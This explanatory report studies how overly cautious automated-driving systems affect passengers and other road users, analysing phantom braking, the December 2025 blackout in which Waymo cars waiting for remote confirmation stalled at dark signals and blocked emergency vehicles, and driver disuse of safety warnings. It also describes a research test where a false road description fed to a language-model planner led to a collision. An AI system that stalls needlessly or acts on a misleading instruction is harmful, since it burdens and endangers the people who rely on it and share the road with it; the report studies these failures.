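Detection software typically scores each object on how likely it is to be a hazard, and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real hazards but also produces more false alarms. How many more depends heavily on the base rate, the share of objects that really are hazards. In an invented example, a car meets one real emergency and a million harmless objects every 100,000 km. If the software catches the emergency but also wrongly flags one harmless object in 100,000, the car brakes needlessly about ten times for every time it needs to.

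The software in this example correctly classifies 99.999 percent of harmless objects, yet only one in eleven of its emergency stops is justified. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million harmless objects to give one needless stop for each necessary one. Accuracy per object therefore poorly predicts what passengers will experience. The ratio of needless to necessary stops and the number of needless stops per 1,000 km are more informative.

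A high ratio doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, because the two kinds of error differ in cost. Let p be the probability that the object is a real hazard, c the cost of a needless emergency stop, and H the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard. Assume that braking in time prevents that harm. Braking then costs (1 − p)c on average and driving on costs pH, so the car should brake when

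p > c / (c + H).

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 0.1 percent. If a shape has a 2 percent chance of being a person, braking is justified as long as hitting someone is more than 49 times as bad as a needless stop. Almost anyone would agree that it is, so the car should brake, even though 49 out of 50 such stops would be unnecessary.

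If the objective leaves out the cost of needless braking, c is zero and so is the threshold, which means the car should brake for any object that has any chance of being a hazard. Training on a collisions-only objective can push a car towards this behaviour even if nobody sets a low threshold by hand. An engineer can also push it that way by adjusting the threshold on a test set made up mostly of real emergencies, where false alarms look much rarer than they will be on the road.

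Needless braking can itself cause injuries. According to Engadget, many of the injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox were sprains and whiplash from sudden braking, and sudden stops and other driving mistakes caused dozens of injuries in one year. These figures are incomplete because they come from workplace-safety records with narrow reporting rules. They also omit the number of stops that prevented a collision, which a designer would need to judge the braking threshold. Drivers using Tesla's driver-assistance system have also experienced needless braking, known as phantom braking, which the American road safety regulator spent four years investigating. Some drivers may switch such a system off.

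A log of the car's detections should help separate phantom braking from freezing. In phantom braking, one object's hazard score jumps, the car brakes hard, and the object then disappears from the detections or turns out to be something harmless, like a plastic bag. If engineers replay the drive with the object labelled correctly, the car should no longer brake hard. If it still does, they should look for another cause.

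Raising the threshold is the quickest way to reduce false alarms, but it makes the car miss more real emergencies. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms from ten per 100,000 km to one, but makes the car miss one real emergency in ten. Over a million kilometres with ten emergencies, the car would make 90 fewer needless stops and miss one emergency. Whether that is an improvement depends on H and c. Missed emergencies are a real concern, since Engadget also reports that Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency.

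Better evidence can reduce both errors. The software might compare camera and radar data, or wait to see whether an object appears in two successive images. Requiring two images would cut a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion only if mistakes in the two were independent. They rarely are, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one image will probably look like one in the next. While the software waits, a car moving at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres every tenth of a second, which could matter if the hazard is real. The car can reduce that distance by braking gently while the evidence is weak and harder as it becomes stronger.

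### Fallback: stopping to ask

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop and request remote help when they are unsure what to do. In standards, the purpose of a fallback stop is to reach a minimal risk condition, but whether the risk is minimal depends on where the car stops. A parking bay is usually fine, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection may be safe itself while forcing everyone else to drive around it.

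A car can also stop for confirmation when its software has already worked out what to do. Waymo employs people who answer requests from its cars, and the car waits for the reply before it acts. For a single car, the delay is usually short and the check may catch an error. But if many cars stop for confirmation at the same time, the people answering can fall behind, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

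A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city that Saturday. According to the utility, the main outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals had gone dark as early as noon. Between then and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area.

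Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers normally cross in the order they arrive. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, however, a car requested confirmation and waited for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to rise far above normal, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

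Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, and the company said afterwards that it was refining them to match its current scale. A rule that suited a small fleet had begun to cause delays as the fleet grew, even if its wording stayed the same.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, emergency, fire and police departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended its service. Some stopped cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, including one call that lasted 53 minutes, and spent two hours and 36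 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

The two accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ on details. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four. The city also warns that its records undercount the problem, because staff had more urgent work than recording it. It adds that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the outage. The comparison with the previous Saturday doesn't separate them either, because that was an ordinary day with working traffic lights.

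Waymo's filing also reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. The regulator defines a stop of that length as one in which the car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says that some had other causes, including ordinary traffic. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis. That can't be right, because only 829 cars were in the area, and The Voice of San Francisco notes that some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA also says that people had to retrieve 63 or more cars, which fits the remaining 4 percent.

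### How the queue grows

A delay of this kind can build up quickly. Suppose cars send 200 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 140. At those rates, the queue grows by 60 cars every minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. The next car to join then waits about 4.3 minutes while the staff answer the 600 requests ahead of it.

Requests don't build up this way when they stay below capacity. If cars sent 130 requests a minute instead of 200, the staff would keep up on average and most waits would stay short. Success in small outages is therefore weak evidence that the staff could handle a large one. Average workloads are misleading for the same reason. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's staff helped stopped cars in California roughly 1,760 times a day in the third quarter of 2026, or just over once a minute. A team could handle that easily and still fall far behind when hundreds of cars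 reach dark signals within the same hour.

A real queue can't grow for ever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose 200 a minute is what the fleet sends when every car is moving. Once 30 percent of the cars are waiting, the other 70 percent send 140 a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. The queue then levels off. More generally, the share of the fleet left waiting settles at

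1 − (requests answered per minute / requests sent per minute when every car is moving)

whenever demand exceeds capacity. If demand doubled to 400 a minute with the same staff, 65 percent of the cars would end up waiting. Traffic jams complicate this in practice, since cars stuck in them reach fewer intersections but also keep others from clearing the road.

The backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If requests fell to 100 a minute, the staff could answer 40 more than arrived each minute, so clearing 600 waiting cars would take 15 minutes. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service, although cars on the road still had to finish trips or get back through the same congestion.

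It isn't publicly known how close Waymo was to capacity beforehand. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company disclosed at a March 2026 hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants. According to SFCTA, it declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the whole fleet has more than 2,500 cars. If all 70 assistants worked at once, each would be responsible for about 36 cars.

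### Deciding which checks to keep

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and blamed an "operational management failure". Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals presented a unique challenge. Both explanations are plausible, because the confirmation rule relied on staff answering promptly, and there were enough staff to do that only while few cars sent requests.

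Whether the rule was overcautious depends on how often the person answering told the car not to go. If staff approved 999 requests out of 1,000, the check could prevent at most one bad crossing for every thousand cars that waited. If they refused one in ten, removing the check would be reckless. The fact that 96 percent of stops ended with the car driving on doesn't show how often staff refused, because some of those cars may have moved only after receiving help. Waymo says it isn't always possible to tell whether the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. Companies can, however, log what the car would have done without an answer and compare it with the reply to see which checks change the outcome and which only add delay.

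Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. Its filing describes an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and need less confirmation. Jain explained that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during a region-wide outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Because the requests all concerned the same event, someone can establish once that the power is out instead of confirming it for every car at every intersection.

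It also removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic. During the December outage, police had to direct traffic at some intersections, and a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop must still recognise an officer waving it through or holding it back. That ability can't be assumed, because the recall Hogan reported in November 2026 covered intersections under manual control. A designer could drop the check for an ordinary dark signal and keep it wherever the car detects a person directing traffic, if that detection is reliable.

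Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff could answer more requests, but only if the cars can reach them. The December blackout also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society considers what would have happened if all wireless communication had failed. Every car that needed an answer from remote staff would then have waited indefinitely. A car therefore needs a default that works without a reply, such as leaving the traffic lane and parking after a set time. It should also start looking for somewhere to park before it enters an intersection.

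## Measuring how users respond to a cautious system

A car that brakes for a plastic bag will annoy its passengers, but this affects safety only if it changes what they do. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means choosing to switch a system on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, as when a driver stops watching the road because the car is steering. Disuse means neglecting a helpful system. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result.

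Excess caution mostly leads to disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause. Someone who has checked twenty warnings and found nothing has good reason to respond more slowly to the twenty-first. Because real emergencies are rare, even good equipment can produce a run of false alarms like this.

In 2015 Bonafide and colleagues measured whether alarms that need no action slow nurses' responses at a children's hospital. They filmed nurses at work and timed their responses to monitor alarms that sounded while they were out of the patient's room. About 87 percent of the clinical alarms in intensive care, and 99 percent on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more of these no-action alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the next response took. The study was observational, so workload may explain part of the delay, because a nurse whose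 patient sets off many alarms is probably busy.

### Lane-keeping systems

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, inspects cars that owners bring to dealerships for servicing to find out how many drivers switch assistance systems off. This method only works for systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts.

IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports on 983 cars from nine manufacturers. Their lane systems, which warn a drifting driver or steer the car back, were on in 51 percent of cases, while other crash-avoidance systems were on in at least 90 percent. An earlier study of Hondas found a wider gap, with lane departure warning on in a third of the cars and forward collision warning on in all but one. Drivers kept one warning and rejected another, so a general dislike of safety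 technology can't explain the difference. Ian Reagan, who led the 2017 study, pointed out that lane alerts can go off fairly often in normal driving when there is no imminent danger.

By 2023 most drivers were leaving their lane departure systems on. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, observed more than 2,000 cars from six manufacturers around Washington, DC, and found the systems on in 87 percent, with rates from 56 to 99 percent depending on the manufacturer. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes this to growing acceptance of the technology and three design changes. Nearly all the newer systems could steer as well as warn. Four of the six manufacturers mainly used vibration or offered it as an option, and the two that used only sounds and visual alerts had much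 lower activation rates. Just over half of the models had moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu.

We can't easily tell how much each change contributed, because they happened together and the two samples contained different makes. The older data suggest that the menu mattered a lot. In 2017, lane keeping was on in 86 percent of Volvo XC90s, whose drivers had to go through several menu steps to turn it off. The type of alert made a modest difference, with systems that vibrated on in 54 percent of cars and systems that beeped on in 46 percent. Hiding a switch raises use without making the system less annoying, so a high activation rate doesn't prove that drivers are content.

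It may still save lives. The reduction in crashes that a system achieves across all cars is roughly

share of driving with the system on × reduction when it is on.

IIHS found that lane departure warning reduced the crashes it was designed to prevent by 11 percent, at a time when many American drivers had it turned off. If it was on for about half of all driving, it would have prevented about 22 percent of those crashes when on, assuming that the drivers who switched it off would have benefited equally. A weaker system can prevent more crashes overall if drivers leave it on more. For example, a strict warning that prevents 30 percent of crashes when on, but is on for 40 percent of driving, prevents 12 percent overall, while a milder one that prevents 20 percent when on, and is on for 90 percent of driving, prevents 18 percent.

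### Speed assistance in Europe

Intelligent speed assistance reads the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and warns drivers who exceed it. Some versions also make the accelerator pedal harder to press or hold the speed down. The European Union has required it on all new cars since July 2024. The rule, quoted in a University of Leeds study, requires that drivers be able to switch the system off and to exceed the limit. The system switches back on each time the car starts, as Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) explains. A dealership inspection would therefore find it on in every car. Logs from the cars could show how often drivers turn it off, but Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis (2026), in *Advances in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving technologies*, report that the EU has no union-wide monitoring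 of such systems in real use.

Survey results vary widely. In a survey of more than 1,500 drivers by the British consumer organisation Which?, 54 percent said they disabled at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time, according to GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'*. Nearly half switched off speed assistance. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that lane keeping was the most disliked system among more than 500 German truck drivers, at 56 percent. Only 16 percent of the truck drivers switched off speed assistance, according to trans.info. Heavy trucks in the EU already have speed limiters, which may give their drivers less reason to object to the newer system.

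Surveys have found much higher rates of drivers turning off safety systems than inspections have. CarExpert reports that 34 percent of British drivers admitted to turning off automatic emergency braking. Another British survey, covered in Centrum.cz's *Za asistenty se v autech připlácejí desetitisíce, řidiči je přesto vypínají*, put the figure at 21.3 percent. Cox and colleagues found the system on in 93 percent of the American cars they inspected. Drivers in the two countries may differ, but surveys and inspections also measure different things. A driver who turns a system off on one trip in twenty can truthfully tell a survey that they disable it, while an inspector would find it switched on 19 times out of 20.

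The same difficulty affects estimates of the harm. Hines (2026) reports in *New IAG study* that 60 percent of Australian drivers in a study by the insurer IAG disabled safety systems, and that keeping them on could have prevented 7,850 casualties. Any such estimate depends on when drivers switch the systems off. Which? notes that lane keeping can work badly on narrow roads and fail to allow for cyclists or parked cars. A driver who disables it only on narrow roads gives up much less protection than one who never has it on, and may even be safer for doing so.

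### Why drivers switch speed assistance off

Errors in reading speed limits are one likely reason. The British testing organisation Thatcham Research drove three cars for three weeks over more than 7,200 km, according to Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů*. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that a system must display the right limit for at least 90 percent of the distance in a test of about 250 miles to gain EU approval. All three cars would have met that threshold on Thatcham's roads. Awan's (2026) *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* reports that the worst car was right for 91.3 percent of the distance, but for only 74.3 percent of the points where the limit changed. The best was right for 98.4 percent of the distance and 90.3 percent of those points.

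The two scores differ because cars do most of their driving well after the last change of limit. Suppose a car passes 20 changes in 100 km, misreads five of them and corrects each error after 1.7 km. It shows the right limit for 91.5 percent of the distance but the wrong one at a quarter of the changes, where drivers are more likely to notice. Some cars also displayed absurd limits of 5 or 100 mph, which don't exist in Britain.

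Thatcham says that drivers respond to such errors by switching the system off. That is plausible, but Thatcham tested the cars and didn't measure how drivers behaved. Most of the people who told Which? that they had disabled speed assistance said they didn't need it, while half of those who had disabled lane keeping said it was dangerous, annoying or distracting. Better sign reading might persuade a driver who is tired of false warnings to switch speed assistance back on, but it won't persuade one who wants to drive at 80 in a 70 zone and finds correct warnings tiresome. In that case the system isn't overcautious, and making it more agreeable could remove its benefit.

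Observations in the United States show that the form of a warning matters a lot. Cox and colleagues found visual speed warnings on in 71 percent of cars, but audible ones on in only 14 percent of the cars that had them. If the drivers were otherwise alike, an audible warning would need to reduce speeding about five times as much as a visual one in each car where it was on to have the same overall effect. An audible warning might work better because a visual one is easy to miss, but a fivefold difference seems unlikely.

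The 14 percent is also well below the share of people who say they would accept such a system. In *ISA in the USA?*, a survey of American drivers, over 60 percent agreed that speed assistance with an advisory warning would be acceptable or that they would keep it on. One explanation is that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a beep they have never heard. IIHS says that the drivers in its own survey on speed alerts had never used the technology. Another explanation is that if manufacturers deliver cars with the sound off, a low activation rate may only mean that few owners looked for the setting. IIHS recommends delivering cars with the warnings on, which would encourage use and help to separate the two explanations.

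Drivers also wanted the warning to come late. Only a quarter to a third accepted an intervention at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, while majorities accepted one at 10 mph over. A fixed 10 mph allowance is lenient where it matters most, since it lets a driver do 30 mph in a 20 mph zone full of pedestrians. IIHS suggests a percentage instead. A 10 percent allowance would trigger the warning at 22 mph in a 20 mph zone and 77 mph in a 70 mph zone.

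Vibration helped with lane keeping, but it does not suit every warning. In a study that ETSC summarises, drivers rated automatic speed control the most acceptable form of speed assistance and found both sounds and a vibrating pedal annoying. The American respondents, by contrast, were more willing to accept a warning than a speed limiter. Designers therefore have to test the specific warning they plan to use.

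### Passengers who want a cautious car

Some users prefer a cautious system. In 2017 Basu and colleagues tested whether people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. Participants first drove in a simulator and later experienced several automated driving styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a style that was significantly more defensive than their own. They also preferred the style they believed to be their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than that. A manufacturer that copied its customers' driving would have given these people a car they liked less.

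This simulator experiment is the best evidence against assuming that passengers will reject a cautious car. A major limitation is that the participants had no real journey to make, so the experiment shows what people like when delay hardly matters to them. Preferences also depended on the traffic situation, so a style that suited someone on an open road might not suit them at a junction.

In *Driving Style* (2019), Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues put 43 people into real driverless pods in a warehouse laid out like a town centre. One group's pod behaved like a careful human driver and "peeked" at each junction before going on. The other group's pod drove straight through without slowing, as though it had already received data from other vehicles showing that the way was clear. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected passengers to prefer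 the human style. It rose in both groups over four rides of about four minutes each.

With only about 20 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. The passengers worked for a car manufacturer, and only seven of them were women. The rise in trust is still useful to anyone planning a test, because it means a first ride may exaggerate how much people will mind a driving style later.

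How a car slows down may matter as much as how cautious it is. Oliveira and colleagues cite a simulator study in which passengers felt uncomfortable when the car did most of its braking in the first part of a manoeuvre, as human drivers do. Two cars can therefore leave the same gap to the vehicle in front but feel quite different to passengers.

Adaptive cruise control shows that people will put up with caution in their own cars when it does something for them. Unlike a speed warning, it takes over some of the work by keeping a set distance from the car ahead. FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) found that 69 percent of drivers used it frequently or always, and 12.8 percent actively switched it off. The survey covered over 13,500 motoring club members, according to the FIA, the international motoring federation.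 They had moderate complaints about how it intervened, but they valued its reliability and comfort.

### The demand for extreme safety

People set a very high standard for self-driving cars when asked directly. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants. In the first, they asked a representative American sample how much safer than the average driver a ride-sharing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Half the sample answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11 percent said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver. At the higher levels of safety, fewer people would accept the self-driving car than an equally safe human driver.

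Shariff and colleagues blame two biases: algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person, and the better-than-average effect. The median participant thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. If they were right, a car 10 percent safer than average would be less safe than their own driving. Participants who rated their own driving more highly did demand a safer car.

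The third study tried to correct the second bias, people's inflated view of their own driving, by telling half the participants about it. Their average rating of their own driving fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then accepted human drivers who were less safe, but didn't significantly lower their standard for self-driving cars. So this bias can't be the whole explanation, although it predicted the survey answers well.

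The exact thresholds are less certain than the general pattern. Participants in the second study read an explanation in which a "50% safer" car halves the risk of dying, then answered on a different scale, the percentage of drivers the car should outperform. Some may have confused the two. The questions were also hypothetical, as Shariff and colleagues acknowledge. But Waymo's growing ridership doesn't refute the findings, since a small minority of people in its markets could account for all of it.

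These questions didn't mention delay. Participants could ask for a car that eliminated 90 percent of accidents without accepting a longer trip or a higher fare, so they might still be impatient once on board. Wanting few accidents also isn't the same as wanting a hesitant car, since a car with better sensors might be both safer and quicker through a junction than one that stops for shadows.

A rough calculation shows why someone might reasonably want a very safe car and still resent longer trips. Shariff and colleagues give an American motorist's lifetime chance of dying in a traffic accident as 1 in 572. Suppose a person makes two trips a day for 60 years, or 43,800 trips, and would lose 40 years of life in a fatal crash. Halving the risk then gains them about 13 days of life on average. If the safer car adds five minutes to every trip, they spend about 152 more days travelling. If every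 minute of delay counts as a minute lost, the gain and loss are equal at around 25 seconds per trip. The true break-even delay is probably longer because people can read or sleep in a robotaxi, and counting injuries and the safety of others would raise it further. But five minutes per trip is still a long delay for the passenger's own share of the benefit.

Passengers notice the delay on every trip, but most will never know that a cautious manoeuvre saved them from a crash. Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies may persuade more people by talking about convenience than by promising safety. Safety promises may even backfire, because research they cite shows that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm, such as a smoke alarm that starts a fire.

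### Choosing what to measure

Anyone testing whether users reject a system has several measures to choose from, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | What it records | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | How many vehicles have the system on | Factory settings and awkward menus can raise or lower it |
| Override rate | How often users cancel or counter an action | Users also override correct actions |
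| Abandoned trips | How often riders cancel or get out early | Fares and waiting times also cause cancellations |
| Repeat use | How many riders come back, and how soon | Riders with no alternative come back anyway |
| Survey answers | What people say they want or do | The answer costs nothing |
| Randomised comparison | How a change of setting affects any of the above | Effects on other people go unrecorded unless someone measures them |

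The first four measures record behaviour, which economists call revealed preference, while surveys record stated preference. Behaviour is usually the better guide to what people will do next, but it reveals little about why, which a designer needs to know before changing anything. Surveys help if they ask about a particular event, with questions like "Why did you switch it off just now?" rather than "Do you like lane keeping?"

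Designers learn more by linking overrides to a log of what the system detected than by studying either alone. If drivers cancel braking mainly when the road is clear, false alarms are the problem. If they cancel speed warnings mainly when the warnings are right, they are rejecting the speed limit. Designers should also track each user after a bad experience, because averages can hide its effect. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* notes that some drivers switch a system off after one bad experience. A system that frightens drivers once a year could therefore lose more users than one that mildly irritates them every week.

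A robotaxi company can measure how riders respond to cautious driving by randomly assigning each rider to one of two driving styles, both within the same safety limits, and keeping them on it for a month or two. Assigning riders works better than assigning trips, because someone whose rides change style from day to day can't form a view of either. Comparing riders who have had many unnecessary stops with riders who have had few, without random assignment, gives weak evidence. The first group probably travels in busier parts of the city, where fares, waits and the alternatives also differ.

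Such a test needs a large but achievable number of riders. Suppose 60 percent of riders normally return within a month and the company wants to detect a fall to 58 percent. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 9,700 riders in each group. The company should also ask riders who leave how they travelled instead.

Comparing the two groups can still understate the effect of making the whole fleet more cautious. If the cautious setting makes trips longer, each car serves fewer people and riders in both groups wait longer for a pick-up, so the difference between the groups does not include the extra wait. Running each setting in separate cities would capture the effect on waiting times, but there would be far fewer units to compare. None of the studies described above randomised driving styles among paying passengers.

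### Letting passengers choose the driving style

If some passengers want caution and others want speed, a company could let them choose. According to research that Shariff and colleagues cite, people distrust an algorithm more when they feel they have less control over it, so offering the choice might reduce rejection even if it changes little about the drive.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a simulated autonomous car whose driving style passengers can adjust with ordinary requests, such as "I'm feeling dizzy" or "We are very late, please be quick". A language model converts the request into weights for speed, smoothness, lane position and collision risk, describes the planned change in plain language, and applies it only if the passenger agrees. Passengers cannot alter a separate, very large penalty for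 paths on which the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 5 percent.

Telling the car to drive conservatively or quickly had little effect on the journey in their test, a merge into moving traffic, because the surrounding traffic determined its pace. The car averaged 3.14 metres per second and took 10.4 seconds to merge when told to be conservative, compared with 3.52 metres per second and 10.0 seconds when told to be quick. The car also didn't always do what the passenger wanted. Its average acceleration and rate of steering were slightly higher after the complaint of dizziness than after the later request to drive normally. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but a message confirming a smoother ride does not guarantee one. The test involved no human passengers.

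In another test, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave the system a description saying that the car had already joined its lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. They applied the resulting weights before the merge was complete, and the car hit another vehicle even though the large penalty was still in force. The planner may have underestimated the chance of a collision, or the penalty may have been too weak to act as a true constraint. The researchers wrote the false description themselves, but a passenger in a hurry could just as easily say that the road is clear.

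Even if a system understood every request perfectly, a user's choices could still put other people at risk. Suppose a quicker setting saves a passenger time worth 50 cents and adds expected harm worth a dollar, of which 30 cents falls on the passenger and 70 cents on people outside the car. The passenger gains 20 cents by choosing it, but the total loss to everyone, including the passenger, is 50 cents. A pedestrian at a crossing has no say in the setting and doesn't know which one the approaching car is using.

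This suggests letting passengers make choices whose drawbacks fall on them, such as gentler acceleration or a longer but smoother route, while keeping the limits on risk to others the same in every setting. However, a passenger who asks for very gentle acceleration may hold up the cars behind, and the person who orders the ride also chooses for everyone else on board. If the passenger is a 13-year-old travelling alone, the company has to decide whether to give the choice to the child, the guardian who pays or neither.

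## Measuring the effects on everyone else on the road

A cautious car can avoid crashing and still surprise the driver behind it or hold up an ambulance. The people affected never chose the car, and crash statistics miss many of them. Waymo, for example, counts a crash in its comparison with human drivers only if something touched the Waymo. So if a driver swerves around a stationary robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi. The rule treats both sides alike, since police records also omit vehicles that made no contact.

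### How often other drivers hit automated cars from behind

A car that brakes unexpectedly shifts some of its own risk to the driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The Waymos drove about 50 million miles, none on freeways, so the researchers excluded freeways from the human figures too.

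| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hit the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| T-bone or angled | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |

The first two rows count only crashes between two vehicles, which is why human drivers have the same rate in both. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos about 40 percent less often than into human-driven cars. But that figure is based on 13 crashes, and the interval just includes 1, so there may be no difference.

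Shares of crashes give the opposite impression from crash rates. Being hit from behind made up 20 percent of Waymo's crashes but only 11 percent of human drivers', because Waymo's other crashes had fallen further. A high share of rear-end crashes is therefore a poor guide to whether a car is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

The comparison also depends on which crashes count. At the time, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report any contact, while human drivers had to report only damage above $1,000 ($300 in Arizona) and often didn't. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of them to the police. So few of these were rear-end crashes that judging four more reportable would raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.78.

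The roads differed as well. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't adjust for this.

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. They show 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48 percent fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. They also show 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the 404 human drivers would have had. Waymo doesn't separate the rear-end crashes in which its car was in front from those in which it was behind.

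The expected number of 169 includes an allowance for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the expected number would be about 115 and the reduction about 23 percent. Some allowance is clearly right, but the 32 percent is a national average and may not suit rear-end crashes, which often cause minor injuries that people don't report.

Waymo publishes its mileage, but most of its competitors don't. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing how often automated cars hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hits them from behind. Among the more serious rear-end crashes of all operators' driverless cars, the ratio was 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers. Because the method uses being hit from behind as a measure of how much a car is driven, it makes a car that causes such crashes by braking abruptly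 look safer than it is.

### Was the car braking too cautiously?

In a rear-end crash, the law usually blames the driver behind for following too closely, but the car in front might still have prevented the crash by driving differently. Suppose two cars are travelling 15 metres apart at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the front car slows at 3 m/s², the second car stops about 14 metres short of it. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the second car hits it at about 41 km/h, even though the initial following distance is the same. The hard braking was a mistake only if nothing ahead required it.

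Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* judged it unlikely that Waymo could have prevented most of its 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. This is useful evidence about blame, but to assess how cautiously the cars were driving, a reviewer would also have to check how hard each one had braked and why.

Jang tried to check whether abrupt braking was distorting the figures. Automated cars were stationary in 52 percent of rear-end impacts and human-driven cars in 65 percent, so the automated cars did not appear to stop unusually often. But this is a weak test, because a stationary car may have just braked hard, like the front car in the example above, which had been stationary for about a tenth of a second when it was hit. Some of the cars that were still moving may also have been braking hard, and Jang's data don't include deceleration.

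Older studies give mixed evidence. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that, in autonomous mode, deceleration raised the odds that a crash was a rear-end crash by 49 percent. It suggests that following drivers may not react in time when the car slows suddenly, but deceleration also includes slowing normally for a red light. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes eight cases in which another vehicle ran into a Waymo that was driving straight ahead. Six of the Waymos had stopped for a traffic signal or sign and two were slowing gradually, so none appears to have been driving too cautiously.

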